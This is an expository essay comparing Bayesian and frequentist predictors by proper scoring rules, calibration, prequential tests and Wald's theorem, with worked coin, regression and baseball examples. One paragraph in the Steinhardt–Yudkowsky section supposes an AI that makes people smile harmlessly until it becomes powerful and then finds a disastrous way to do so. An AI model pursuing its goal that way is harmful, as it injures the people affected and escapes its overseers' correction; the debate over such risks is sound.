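# Comparing Bayesian and frequentist predictors by their forecasts alone

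## Two kinds of predictor and how forecasts are scored

A predictor is any rule that uses past data to forecast an outcome nobody has seen yet, such as tomorrow's rain, a patient's survival or the next toss of a coin. Statisticians build predictors in two main traditions, the frequentist and the Bayesian, which disagree about what a probability is and about whether an analysis should start from beliefs held before the data arrived. Predictors from both traditions produce the same kind of forecast, so the same formula can score both by comparing their forecasts with the outcomes.

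For a frequentist, a probability is a fact about repeatable events. A coin has probability one half of landing heads if it lands heads half the time in a long series of similar tosses. For a Bayesian, a probability is a degree of belief, so it can apply to anything a person is unsure of. The difference matters most for a model's unknown parameters, which nobody observes directly, such as this coin's chance of heads (call it θ). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) explains that frequentists do not assign probabilities to hypotheses about θ, because a hypothesis is either true or false and has no frequency. Bayesians do assign them probabilities, and the rest of their method follows from that.

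### Three heads in three tosses

A frequentist chooses a procedure for its long-run behaviour, meaning how often and how badly it would go wrong over many uses. A standard way to estimate a parameter θ is R. A. Fisher's method of maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed data most probable. For k heads in n tosses, that value is k/n. The frequentist can then insert the estimate into the model to get a forecast, called a plug-in prediction.

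A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over θ that expresses belief before seeing the data. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior weight of each value of θ by the probability of the data under that value, then rescales the results to add up to one. This gives the posterior, the distribution over θ after seeing the data. To forecast, the Bayesian averages the forecasts from all values of θ, weighting each by the posterior. This average is the posterior predictive.

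Suppose a coin has shown three heads in three tosses. Maximum likelihood gives θ = 3/3, so the plug-in forecast gives heads probability 1 on the next toss.

The Bayesian forecast depends on the prior. A uniform prior spreads belief evenly over every θ from 0 to 1. It is usually defended by the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour one over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) traces this principle to Pierre-Simon Laplace and other early probabilists. Three heads have probability θ³, so the posterior density is 4θ³ (the 4 makes it add up to one), and the average of θ under that density is 4/5. The same calculation for k heads in n tosses gives (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, and it is equivalent to adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to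 the record. Harold Jeffreys later proposed a prior that puts more weight near 0 and 1 and leads to the same conclusions whatever scale is used for the parameter. For a coin it adds half a head and half a tail, so the forecast after three heads is 3.5/4, or 0.875.

The gap between 1 and 4/5 comes from averaging over θ as well as from the prior. Under the uniform prior the posterior peaks at θ = 1, so a Bayesian who plugged in that single value would also forecast heads with certainty. Averaging over the other values lowers the forecast. For one toss, the result equals the forecast from plugging in the posterior mean, but for more than one toss the two can differ. The posterior predictive probability that the next two tosses are both heads is 2/3, while squaring the posterior mean of 0.8 gives 0.64. The posterior predictive figure is higher because a fourth head would itself be evidence that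 the coin favours heads.

The same effect appears with measurements. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari, 2013) works through a bell-curve model with variance 1 and an unknown mean. After n observations, a plug-in forecast of the next one still has variance 1. The posterior predictive under a flat prior has variance 1 + 1/n, because it also includes uncertainty about the mean. With four observations its variance is 1.25, so the plug-in forecast is too narrow.

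A frequentist need not use k/n, however, and can arrive at the same estimate as a Bayesian. Over many runs of three tosses of a fair coin, the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value is 0.083 with maximum likelihood and 0.030 with Laplace's formula. For a coin with θ = 0.95, maximum likelihood does better, at 0.016 against 0.038. A frequentist who cares mainly about coins that are not far from fair can therefore adopt Laplace's formula without appealing to a prior. Pulling estimates towards a middle value in this way is a simple example of shrinkage.

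### Grading the three forecasts

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The two most common rules for yes-or-no events are the Brier score and the log score. For a coin flip, let p be the stated probability of heads, and let y be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is (p − y)². The log score, which goes back to I. J. Good in 1952, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower is better for both, although some authors flip the sign so that higher is better. Squared error applies the same idea as the Brier score to quantities such as temperatures or batting averages. It is the square of the difference between the predicted and observed values.

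| Forecast | Probability of heads | Log score if heads | Log score if tails | Brier score if heads | Brier score if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, plug-in | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 | 1 |
| Uniform prior | 0.8 | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.875 | 0.134 | 2.079 | 0.016 | 0.766 |

Maximum likelihood scores best under both rules if the fourth toss is heads and worst under both if it is tails. After tails, its average log score can never recover, because it gave tails a probability of zero. One toss is little evidence of which predictor is better, so comparisons use an average over many outcomes.

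With more data, the three forecasts for this coin nearly agree. After 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, maximum likelihood gives 0.3000, the uniform prior 0.3004 and the Jeffreys prior 0.3002, a spread of less than 0.0004. Gelman and colleagues explain that this happens because the prior contributes one factor to the posterior, while the data contribute one factor per observation. If the true chance were 0.3, it would take millions more tosses to distinguish the differences in the forecasts' scores from luck. The choice of method matters for prediction when data are scarce relative to what must be estimated, which can happen even with a large dataset if the model has thousands of parameters.

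### Why an honest forecast scores best

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of heads is q but announces p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Only the second term depends on p, so the expected score is lowest only when p = q. For the log score, the expected penalty −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) is also lowest at p = q.

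Scoring rules that look just as sensible can reward exaggeration. One example is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, |p − y|. If a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.8, announcing 0.8 gives an expected penalty of 0.32, while announcing 1 gives 0.2. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises the expected penalty from 0.16 to 0.2. Comparing a cautious predictor with a bold one under an improper rule may therefore measure only boldness.

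Because the log score is proper, the posterior predictive has the best expected log score of any forecast made from the same data, as Clarke and Yao (2023) show in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*. In the coin example, someone whose posterior gives heads a 0.8 chance expects the best score from forecasting 0.8. But the proof takes the expectation over the posterior, so the result holds only for someone who accepts the model and the prior. If either is badly wrong, the forecast can be bad as well. Clarke and Yao hold that a predictor is discredited if its forecasts don't match outcomes to within its stated uncertainty.

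Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that a perfect forecaster scores best under every proper rule in the long run, but that different rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Suppose the coin's true chance of heads is 0.95 and the three forecasters keep repeating their numbers. Maximum likelihood then ranks first under the Brier score, with an average approaching 0.050, compared with 0.053 for the Jeffreys prior and 0.070 for the uniform prior. Under the log score it ranks last, because its penalty becomes infinite as soon as one tail appears. Which ranking to use depends on how serious a confident mistake is in the application, which statistics cannot determine.

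### Calibration and sharpness

People often check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen.

Calibration is desirable but easy to achieve. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those frequencies, so the overall rate is still 30%. Both forecasters are calibrated, but the second is sharper, meaning that the forecasts are closer to 0% or 100%. The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects this difference. It is 0.21 for the first forecaster and 0.09 for the second.

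Suppose a third forecaster rounds the sharper forecasts to 100% and 0%. These forecasts are overconfident, since rain falls on only 90% of the "certain" days and on 10% of the "impossible" ones. Their average Brier score is 0.10, slightly worse than 0.09 but still far better than 0.21. The score splits into 0.01 for miscalibration and 0.09 for the uncertainty that remains after correcting for it. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), Sanders found such a split for the Brier score in 1963, and DeGroot and Fienberg extended it to proper scores in general in 1983. Under the log score, the third forecaster receives an infinite penalty, because it sometimes rains on days given a 0% chance of rain.

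Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, showed by simulation that a calibration check can fail to distinguish an ideal forecaster from worse ones. In each of 10,000 rounds they drew a number representing the state of the atmosphere, then an outcome scattered around it with variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew the state and issued exactly the right distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignored the state and issued the same distribution every time, with variance 2. Two others saw the state but distorted their forecasts. To check calibration, they recorded where each outcome fell within the distribution forecast for it. If a forecaster is calibrated, about a tenth of outcomes should land in each tenth of the distribution. The resulting chart was essentially flat for all four forecasters, even though the ideal forecaster's 90% range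 was about 3.3 units wide and the climatological forecaster's about 4.7. Gneiting and colleagues concluded that a forecaster should aim for the sharpest forecasts that calibration permits, and they use proper scores to rank competitors because those scores reflect both calibration and sharpness.

The always-30% forecaster is useful as a reference. A Brier score of 0.09 means little by itself, since it would be poor in a desert and excellent in a place with changeable weather. Meteorologists therefore report skill scores, which measure a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the improvement a perfect forecast would achieve. In the rain example, the skill score is (0.21 − 0.09)/0.21, or about 57%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score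 is proper, and that raw scores are directly comparable only when the competitors forecast exactly the same set of cases. The raw scores of a Bayesian forecast for one winter and a frequentist forecast for another are therefore not directly comparable.

### Which outcomes to score

All of this assumes that the outcomes were not used to build the predictor. The maximum likelihood forecast has a perfect score on the three tosses that produced it, because it predicts heads every time and all three were heads. Gelman and colleagues point out that a fitted model will, on average, predict its own data better than new data, even when the family of models contains the true one. A model with more parameters can fit more of the chance variation in its data. Gelman and colleagues, who work as Bayesians, leave the prior out when they calculate predictive accuracy, because it matters there only through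 the forecasts it helps to produce. They add that when data are sparse, a poor prior can make those forecasts poor.

The simplest remedy is to build the predictor on one part of the data and score it on the rest, the held-out outcomes. The predictor is then never scored on data used to build it, but the method uses data inefficiently, which matters when data are few.

Cross-validation uses every observation for both fitting and scoring. The analyst cuts the data into, say, ten parts, builds the predictor on nine, scores it on the tenth, and repeats until every part has been used for scoring. In the extreme version, leave-one-out, each part is a single observation. The scores still depend on the data at hand. In the coin example, all three tosses were heads, so leaving out any one leaves two heads, from which the forecasts are 1 (maximum likelihood), 0.75 (uniform) and 0.833 (Jeffreys). Because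 the data contain no tails, the missing toss is always heads, and maximum likelihood scores a perfect 0 and looks like the best of the three.

Cross-validation also needs pieces that are roughly independent, which is a problem for data that arrive in time order, because a predictor fitted to Tuesday and Thursday has information about Wednesday that a real forecast would lack. One-step-ahead testing avoids this by forecasting each outcome from the earlier ones alone and then scoring the forecast. For the three heads, the uniform prior gives successive forecasts of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, with a total log score of 1.386, while the Jeffreys prior gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.833, with a total of 1.163. Maximum likelihood has no forecast for the first toss, since zero heads divided by zero tosses is undefined, so someone has to supply one from outside the data. The test requires only the forecasts and the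 outcomes, which is all that the statistician Philip Dawid's prequential principle allows an assessor to use.

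## The argument that only forecasts and outcomes count

Dawid's principle is the formal version of an argument people often make when Bayesians and frequentists disagree: stop arguing and compare the predictions. This black-box argument treats a predictor as a sealed box that turns past data into forecasts. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The task is to forecast outcomes that someone will later observe.
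2. The quality of a forecast depends only on the forecast and the outcome.
3. A predictor's scores on held-out outcomes are good evidence of how it will score on later ones.
4. So, given enough held-out outcomes, nobody has a further reason to prefer a predictor because it is Bayesian or because it is frequentist.

The first premise limits the argument's scope. A researcher who wants to know whether a drug lowers blood pressure is asking about a cause, and a good forecast of patients' blood pressure may not answer that. But this limit favours neither Bayesians nor frequentists. Bruno de Finetti, whose work shaped modern subjective Bayesianism, regarded parameters as tools for prediction at most. Dawid (2018), in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, explains that de Finetti saw predicting things not yet observed as the main aim of statistical inference, and thought people should compare their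 probabilities with what happens.

The second premise seems true for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If two forecasters both give a 70% chance of rain, that person makes the same choice and gets the same result with either. People also care what a predictor costs and whether they can understand it. A doctor may prefer a formula she can check by hand to a slightly more accurate one that she can't. But Bayesians and frequentists both build simple formulas and opaque ones, so this is no reason to prefer either.

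A Bayesian might object that forecasts should also be consistent with one another. Suppose a forecaster gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6, and gives no rain 0.6 as well. This forecaster should regard £0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. Anyone who sells the forecaster both tickets collects £1.20 and pays out £1. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and the need to avoid one is a standard argument for Bayesianism. But this inconsistency is visible in the forecasts, and a proper score already penalises it. The two Brier scores add up to 0.52 whether or not it rains, while a forecast of 0.5 for each would give 0.50. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) argues that such consistency requirements place no restriction on forecasts made at different times. No one can make a Dutch book against a forecaster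 who issues a single probability each day, whatever method the forecaster uses.

The third premise, that past predictive performance is the guide to future performance, is the most doubtful. Dawid gives it as the basic idea of the prequential approach in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, but it can fail if conditions change. Someone who knows that a predictor of electricity demand was built only on weekday data should not trust it on a Sunday, however good its scores. Information beyond its forecasts and outcomes matters here, but the useful information is about the data, and a Bayesian or a frequentist predictor could have the same limitation. The premise also needs enough outcomes. Before any arrive, a user may still have grounds to trust a predictor, since some forecasting methods are calibrated by construction.

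### The weak and strong prequential principles

The word "prequential" combines "predictive" and "sequential". Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, presents the prequential approach as an approach to statistical theory in general. Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, define a weak prequential principle, under which a criterion for judging how well one-step-ahead forecasts match the outcomes may depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes observed. The source of the forecasts is irrelevant, as is what the forecaster would have predicted after different data. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, proposes to test any probability model against outcomes in this way, whether or not it expresses someone's personal beliefs.

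The Brier score, the log score and calibration checks all obey the principle, but it is easy to invent a reasonable-sounding criterion that doesn't. Suppose a Bayesian with a uniform prior watches a coin whose true chance of heads is 0.9. Before the first toss, this Bayesian gives heads a probability of 1/2 on every toss. After seeing 999 tosses, they forecast about 0.9 for the thousandth. A critic who compared the outcomes with the original 1/2 would find an average gap of 0.4, although nearly all the forecasts were good. Dawid and Vovk use this kind of comparison as an example of a violation, because nobody could work out the original probabilities from the forecasts alone.

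A score alone does not tell anyone whether a poor result was bad luck. For that, a statistician needs to know how often forecasts would do this badly if they were right, and the answer can depend on the forecaster's whole model. Dawid and Vovk construct a case with two forecasters of a series of numbers:

- The first believes that each number equals half the previous one plus random noise with variance 1.
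- The second believes that every number after the first is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 2 and variance 1.

The two forecasters make the same forecast for the first number. Suppose every number turns out to be 4. From the second number on, the first forecaster predicts half of 4, which is 2, with variance 1. The second forecaster also predicts 2 with variance 1, so their forecasts are identical throughout.

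A critic then uses each model to calculate how likely it was, before any data arrived, that a number as high as 4 would appear at some late point in the series. The probability is 0.00027 under the first model and 0.023 under the second. The critic would reject the first forecaster far more firmly, even though both made the same forecasts and saw the same outcomes. The difference comes entirely from what the first forecaster would have predicted after numbers that never occurred.

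The strong prequential principle rules this out. It requires the probability calculation behind a test to hold for every model that could have produced the forecasts, at least when there are many outcomes. Many useful tests meet this standard. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 90% chance on 100 days and a 10% chance on 300 days. The expected number of rainy days is 90 + 30 = 120. Each day adds p(1 − p) = 0.09 to the variance, so the total variance is 36 and the standard deviation is 6. If it rains on 138 days, the count is three standard deviations too high. If the forecasts were right, a count that high would occur only about once in 740 such periods. Dawid notes that this test works for almost any distribution behind the forecasts, so a critic can use it without knowing anything about the forecaster.

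Dawid and Vovk explain why such tests exist by imagining a gambler who bets against the forecaster. The gambler starts with £1, bets at the odds the forecaster announces, and may never go into debt. If the forecasts are right, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20, and the chance that it ever reaches £c is at most 1/c. If the gambler gets rich, that is therefore evidence against the forecasts.

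The gambler may also be a rival forecaster. If the rival stakes money in proportion to their own probabilities, each outcome multiplies their capital by the probability they gave it, divided by the probability the forecaster gave it. For three heads in three tosses, the Jeffreys prior gave the sequence a probability of 0.3125 and the uniform prior gave it 0.25. A gambler using the Jeffreys forecasts against the uniform ones would have turned £1 into £1.25. The natural logarithm of 1.25 is 0.223, which equals the gap between their total log scores of 1.163 and 1.386. So a gap in log scores can also be read as the result of a bet, and settling the bet requires no opinion about where either set of probabilities came from.

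Bayesian and frequentist forecasts may differ little in the long run if both pass a strict enough calibration check. *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) showed that any two sequences of forecasts that pass such a check on the same outcomes must come to agree. The ordinary check is too weak, since someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day can pass it if it rains on 30% of days. The stricter check also looks at subsets of days picked out by any rule a computer could follow, such as days that come after two rainy ones. It matters what information the rules may use, and Dawid accepts that the correct probabilities vary with the information available.

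A similar result holds for total scores. Dawid calls a forecasting system efficient if no rival can beat its total log score by an ever-growing margin when the model is right. Bayesian systems are efficient if their prior gives some weight to every parameter value. Plug-in systems are also efficient if they use a sufficiently good estimator and update it after every observation. The difference between the total scores of any two efficient systems stays bounded. For a coin with 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, the uniform prior's total log score is better than the Jeffreys prior's by about 0.36. If the share of heads stays at 30%, the margin will still be about 0.36 after a million tosses, so the difference per toss shrinks towards zero. Scores can distinguish Bayesian from frequentist predictors more clearly when the model is wrong.

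### One rule, two labels

Another reason for ignoring the prior is that outsiders often cannot tell whether there was one. Dawid and Vovk point out that anyone with a rule for issuing one-step-ahead probabilities has, in effect, a joint probability distribution over whole sequences of outcomes, obtained by multiplying those probabilities together. This is true of frequentists as well as Bayesians. Vovk and Shen conclude in *Prequential Randomness* that rejecting a series of forecasts means rejecting every probability distribution that could have produced it.

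Even the maximum likelihood forecast k/n, which seems far from Bayesian, fits this description. Suppose the frequentist forecasts 1/2 for the first toss, when k/n is undefined. After one head the forecast is 1, and it stays there as long as only heads appear. A Bayesian who is certain that the coin has either two heads or two tails, and thinks the two equally likely, would issue the same forecasts until both faces have appeared. At that point the Bayesian has seen something they considered impossible and has no forecast, while the frequentist continues to forecast k/n.

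Ridge regression is a more practical example. Ordinary linear regression predicts a quantity y from a list of features x by giving each feature a weight w, choosing the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors. With many features and few data, the weights can become very large because they fit noise. Ridge regression is a form of shrinkage that adds a penalty to this sum, equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights. A frequentist can choose λ by cross-validation, without mentioning beliefs.

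A Bayesian can start from a model in which y equals x·w plus bell-curve noise with variance σ², and a prior in which each weight has a bell curve centred on zero with variance τ². The most probable weights after seeing the data then follow in three lines:

posterior(w) ∝ exp(−Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ·w)² / 2σ²) × exp(−Σwⱼ² / 2τ²)

−2σ² log posterior(w) = Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ·w)² + (σ²/τ²) Σwⱼ² + constant

largest posterior(w) ⇔ smallest Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ·w)² + λ Σwⱼ², where λ = σ²/τ²

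Ridge regression minimises the last expression. A stronger penalty corresponds to a firmer prior belief that the weights are small. With one feature, the ridge weight is Σxy / (Σx² + λ). If Σxy is 12 and Σx² is 4, ordinary regression gives a weight of 3, and ridge regression with λ = 2 gives 2. A Bayesian with noise variance 2 and prior variance 1 also gets 2.

The match is exact for single-number forecasts, because a bell-shaped posterior has its peak at its mean, but forecasts of whole probability distributions can differ. For a new case with x = 3, both statisticians predict 6, but a plug-in forecast has variance 2 and the posterior predictive has variance 5, because it also includes uncertainty about the weight. The two forecasts would tie under squared error but differ under the log score. This difference does not always separate Bayesians from frequentists, since textbook frequentist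 prediction intervals for ordinary regression also allow for uncertainty about the weights.

### Telling a Bayesian from the outside

Add-one smoothing, which adds 1 to the count of each possible symbol, extends Laplace's rule of succession to any number of symbols. It is still the Bayesian forecast under a uniform prior. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) list it among the frequentist plug-ins when they test whether language models predict as a Bayesian would, although they acknowledge that it is a posterior predictive.

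Their question came from a dispute over how language models learn from examples in their input. Some researchers hold that the models behave like Bayesians. Others have objected that a model's forecast often changes when the same examples appear in a different order, which would not happen to an exact Bayesian who considers the order irrelevant. Chlon and colleagues accepted this but argued that order effects matter for prediction only through what they cost in log score. They gave two versions of the open model Qwen2.5 a string of random symbols, either 0 and 1 or the digits 0 to 3, and recorded the probabilities it gave to the next symbol, averaged over different orderings of the string. They then measured, in bits, how far these probabilities were from three reference forecasts:

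- a Bayesian forecast with the Jeffreys prior, which adds 1/2 to every count
- the maximum likelihood plug-in, which adds nothing
- add-one smoothing

With four possible symbols and only one example, the reference forecasts differ sharply. Maximum likelihood gives the symbol already seen a probability of 1, the Jeffreys forecast gives it 0.5, and add-one smoothing gives it 0.4. To keep the distances finite, Chlon and colleagues mixed 1% of a uniform forecast into every prediction. The smaller model was 3.3 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to maximum likelihood, and the larger one 3.8 bits closer. The smaller model's margin fell to 0.76 bits after four examples and 0.001 bits after 256, because the reference forecasts were by then almost identical. Against add-one smoothing, the margin at four examples was at most 0.017 bits. Elsewhere it was even smaller, and the models were sometimes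 closer to add-one smoothing.

They found the same pattern when the model had to continue a series of numbers that followed a straight line with noise. The frequentist reference here was the ordinary regression forecast, which had the same centre as the Bayesian one but left out uncertainty about the line. The smaller model was closer to the Bayesian forecast by 0.65 bits with four examples and by 0.15 bits with 16.

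These results show that the models give some probability to symbols they have not seen and spread their forecasts more widely when they have little data. The results can't show that the models are Bayesian, because a frequentist who adds 1/2 to every count would match the reference perfectly. The same rule also comes from information theory, where it is called the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator after the two researchers who published it in 1981 as a method for compressing data.

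### The evil twin

An economist asked the Bayesian statistician Andrew Gelman why anyone should fit Bayesian hierarchical models, in which related groups share information, when frequentist versions exist. In the blog post *An economist wrote in*, Gelman answered that a non-Bayesian can do anything a Bayesian can by taking some summary of the posterior and calling it an "estimator". He joked that Ms. Bayesian has an evil twin in a mirror world who distrusts Bayesian methods but copies her every calculation, saying "regularizer" where she says "prior".

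Gelman adds that the twin may find it harder to justify her choices, because she can't appeal to a model of how the data came about. That matters to a colleague deciding whether to trust a new method, but it doesn't change the twin's score, because her forecasts are the same as Ms. Bayesian's.

Gelman's case for Bayesian methods in practice is about forecasts and estimates rather than philosophy. He says the usual frequentist procedures for grouped data tend to shrink estimates too little and so overstate effect sizes. The statistician Richard McElreath made a similar point in the comments. His colleagues' frequentist software often fails to converge or returns a variance of exactly zero, which he blames on the algorithm rather than the philosophy. If they are right, those particular procedures should score worse, and a frequentist could fix the problem by shrinking more.

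The copying also goes both ways. Another commenter observed that the Laplace prior, which is sharply peaked at zero, seemed to become popular with Bayesians only after frequentists had introduced the lasso. The lasso is a relative of ridge regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares, and its estimate is the most probable value under the Laplace prior. Gelman agreed that ideas flow both ways.

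### A challenge with 25 numbers

In 2009 a commenter on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, proposed a direct contest between a Bayesian and a frequentist. He would generate 25 numbers from a distribution he kept secret, and each contestant would estimate its mean and standard deviation. If one dataset was not enough, he could generate 100 and check whether each side's 95% intervals contained the true value about 95 times.

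He posted a first dataset with values from about −314 to 711, an average of 292 and a standard deviation of 264. If both assume a bell curve, a frequentist would calculate a 95% interval for the mean of about 183 to 401, and a Bayesian using the customary vague prior would get exactly the same interval. Their results in the contest could differ on this dataset only if somebody chose a different model or a more informative prior.

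Another commenter objected that the challenger's choice of distributions was itself a kind of random draw, so a friend who knew his habits could build them into a prior and win. The challenger replied that a frequentist could win just as easily by looking over his shoulder while he wrote the program. He also said he would use only distributions that were already in his software and took no more than a minute's thought, information that a Bayesian could have used in a prior.

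The objection is right that the winner depends on the test cases. A method that shrinks its estimates towards zero will do well if the challenger tends to choose small numbers and badly if he tends to choose large ones. But this is a problem for the third premise, and it affects any comparison of methods, including one between two Bayesians. A contest shows which method does better on problems chosen in the same way, so it is informative to the extent that those problems resemble the ones people want solved. Tests on real data that neither side selected are therefore more useful than puzzles set by an opponent.

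The challenger also asked for a mean and a standard deviation, which only he knew. To test forecasts in the sense of the black-box argument, he could have withheld a 26th number and asked each side for a probability distribution over its value.

### Steinhardt and Yudkowsky

A longer dispute on LessWrong in 2014 was about whether a good predictor needs a Bayesian justification. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who had been a convinced Bayesian, published *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* there. His main example came from online learning, the study of methods that repeatedly make a prediction and then adjust to the outcome.

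Suppose you bet on horse races after seeing the bets of n other people. No method can guarantee good bets, because all the others may bet badly. Steinhardt aims to do nearly as well as whoever turns out to be the best of them. Your regret is your total loss minus that person's total loss.

A standard method starts every bettor with the same weight and, after each race, multiplies each weight by e^(−ηL), where L is the bettor's loss on that race, scaled from 0 to 1, and η controls how quickly the weights change. You spread your next bet across the bettors in proportion to their weights. With n bettors and a suitable η, your average regret over T races is at most √(ln n / 2T). For a billion bettors, that limit is 0.32 after 100 races, 0.10 after 1,000 and 0.03 after 10,000. The guarantee holds for every possible series of results, even if an opponent fixes the races. It doesn't require the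 races to be independent or anyone's model to be correct.

The number of bettors matters little because only its logarithm enters the bound. Under the log score with η set to 1, the factor e^(−L) is the probability that a bettor gave to the actual result, so reweighting by it is Bayes' theorem with a uniform prior over the bettors, as Steinhardt remarks. The combined forecast assigns the whole series of results the average of the probabilities that the n bettors gave it, which is at least 1/n of the best bettor's probability. Its total log score is therefore worse than the best bettor's by at most ln n, which is 20.7 for a billion bettors, however many races there are.

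So the same rule can use a Bayesian calculation and have a frequentist guarantee. Steinhardt points out that the guarantee doesn't depend on believing the prior. For other kinds of loss, the rules that achieve such guarantees differ from Bayesian updating.

The usefulness of the guarantee still depends on the list of bettors. Suppose each of T races has two possible results and the loss is the distance between forecast and result. Someone could list a bettor for every possible series of results. One of these 2^T bettors will have no loss, so the guarantee limits the average loss to 0.59, which is worse than the 0.5 guaranteed by forecasting 50% every time. Someone who picks a shorter list is using the kind of knowledge that a Bayesian would express in a prior.

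Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and writes about the risks of AI, replied that Steinhardt had mistaken the purpose of Bayesianism. Yudkowsky sees it as a theory of good reasoning, not a collection of algorithms. He was happy for people to use any algorithm that performs well, but he thought that when a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. To change his mind, someone would have to refute several theorems that support Bayesian reasoning, including the Dutch book argument, and offer an alternative that survives the same scrutiny.

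Dutch book arguments did not persuade Steinhardt. He would rather match reality than be perfectly consistent, and he compared the demand for consistency to stopping a profitable trading program to check that no subset of its trades loses money. Yudkowsky answered that a method which inherently produces Dutch books must be giving some wrong answers, even with unlimited computing power. They were partly addressing different questions, since Steinhardt wanted a way to find good methods with limited resources and Yudkowsky wanted a standard for an ideal reasoner. When Yudkowsky asked for a working frequentist algorithm with no Bayesian explanation, another commenter offered a method for inferring causal structure from data. He knew of nobody who could write down the probability model required to apply Bayes' theorem in that case. This shows that a Bayesian explanation is missing, but not that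 one is impossible.

Yudkowsky also raised a problem for the third premise. He asked how Steinhardt's approach would handle an AI that learned to make people smile, did so harmlessly in every past case, and then found a disastrous way of producing smiles once it became powerful enough. Its record would look excellent until it failed. Steinhardt suggested letting the system ask its programmers for guidance at a small fixed penalty, so that it would ask whenever it was seriously unsure. He admitted that this was only a sketch, and argued that Bayesians face the problem too, because they give the sudden change a low prior probability, which may be wrong.

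### Wald's complete class theorem

One of the theorems on Yudkowsky's list bears directly on whether frequentist methods can be as good as Bayesian ones. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) measured every rule for turning data into a decision by its risk, the average loss it would produce if the parameter had a given true value. A Bayes rule minimises average risk under some prior. Wald proved that, under weak conditions, for any other rule there is a Bayes rule whose risk is no greater at any value of the parameter.

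Suppose a statistician sees three tosses of a coin but uses only the first, estimating the chance of heads as 2/3 after a head and 1/3 after a tail. A Bayesian who thinks the order irrelevant would give head-tail-tail and tail-head-tail the same estimate, so no prior of theirs leads to this rule. Averaging the statistician's estimate over the three tosses gives (k + 3)/9, where k is the number of heads. This is a Bayes rule whose prior is equivalent to adding three imaginary heads and three imaginary tails to the record. Its average squared error is never higher than the original rule's. For a fair coin the error is 0.009, compared with 0.028 for the original rule. For a coin with a 0.95 chance of heads it is 0.092 compared with 0.095, and for a coin that always lands the same way the two rules tie.

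But the theorem doesn't show that every Bayes rule is good. When the chance of heads is 0.95, the frequentist estimate k/n has far less error than the rule with six imaginary tosses. Always answering zero is also a Bayes rule, for a prior that rules out any chance of heads. Steinhardt objects on these grounds that the theorem doesn't help anyone choose a rule, since it guarantees that a better Bayes rule exists without identifying a prior that will do well in practice. Many frequentist methods are also Bayes rules for some prior, so the theorem gives no reason to reject them.

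Even if Yudkowsky is right that every method that works has a Bayesian explanation, that is no reason to score a forecast higher or lower. If two forecasters both say 70% and only one can supply the explanation, the outcome makes them equally right or wrong. If the other forecaster's rule is inferior in Wald's sense, its average loss is higher for some values of the parameter and lower for none, and a long enough record will reflect that. Lowering the score further because the rule is not Bayesian would count the same fault twice. The theorem is more useful before there are any outcomes, when someone designing a predictor can discard any inferior rule. In the coin example, that eliminates the rule that ignores two of the three tosses, but not k/n, Laplace's formula or the Jeffreys forecast.

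## Predicting baseball batting averages

A baseball player's batting average is the number of hits divided by the number of at-bats, the official attempts to get a hit. It corresponds to k/n in the coin example, with the player's ability in place of the coin's chance of heads. Wald's theorem gives no reason to discard k/n for a single coin. But in 1956 Charles Stein proved that when three or more quantities are measured with bell-curve errors, using each measurement as the estimate is inferior in Wald's sense, because another rule has a lower total squared error on average, whatever the true values are.

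Baseball became a standard test of Bayesian and frequentist predictors because researchers can make forecasts from a season's early games and check them against the later ones.

### Eighteen players in 1970

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, used the batting averages of 18 players over their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to forecast their averages for the rest of the season. They wanted to include Roberto Clemente, an exceptionally good hitter, because an extreme player is a hard case for a method that pulls estimates together. The *New York Times* listed Clemente with 45 at-bats on April 26. The other 17 were all the other players it listed with 45 at-bats on that day or on May 3.

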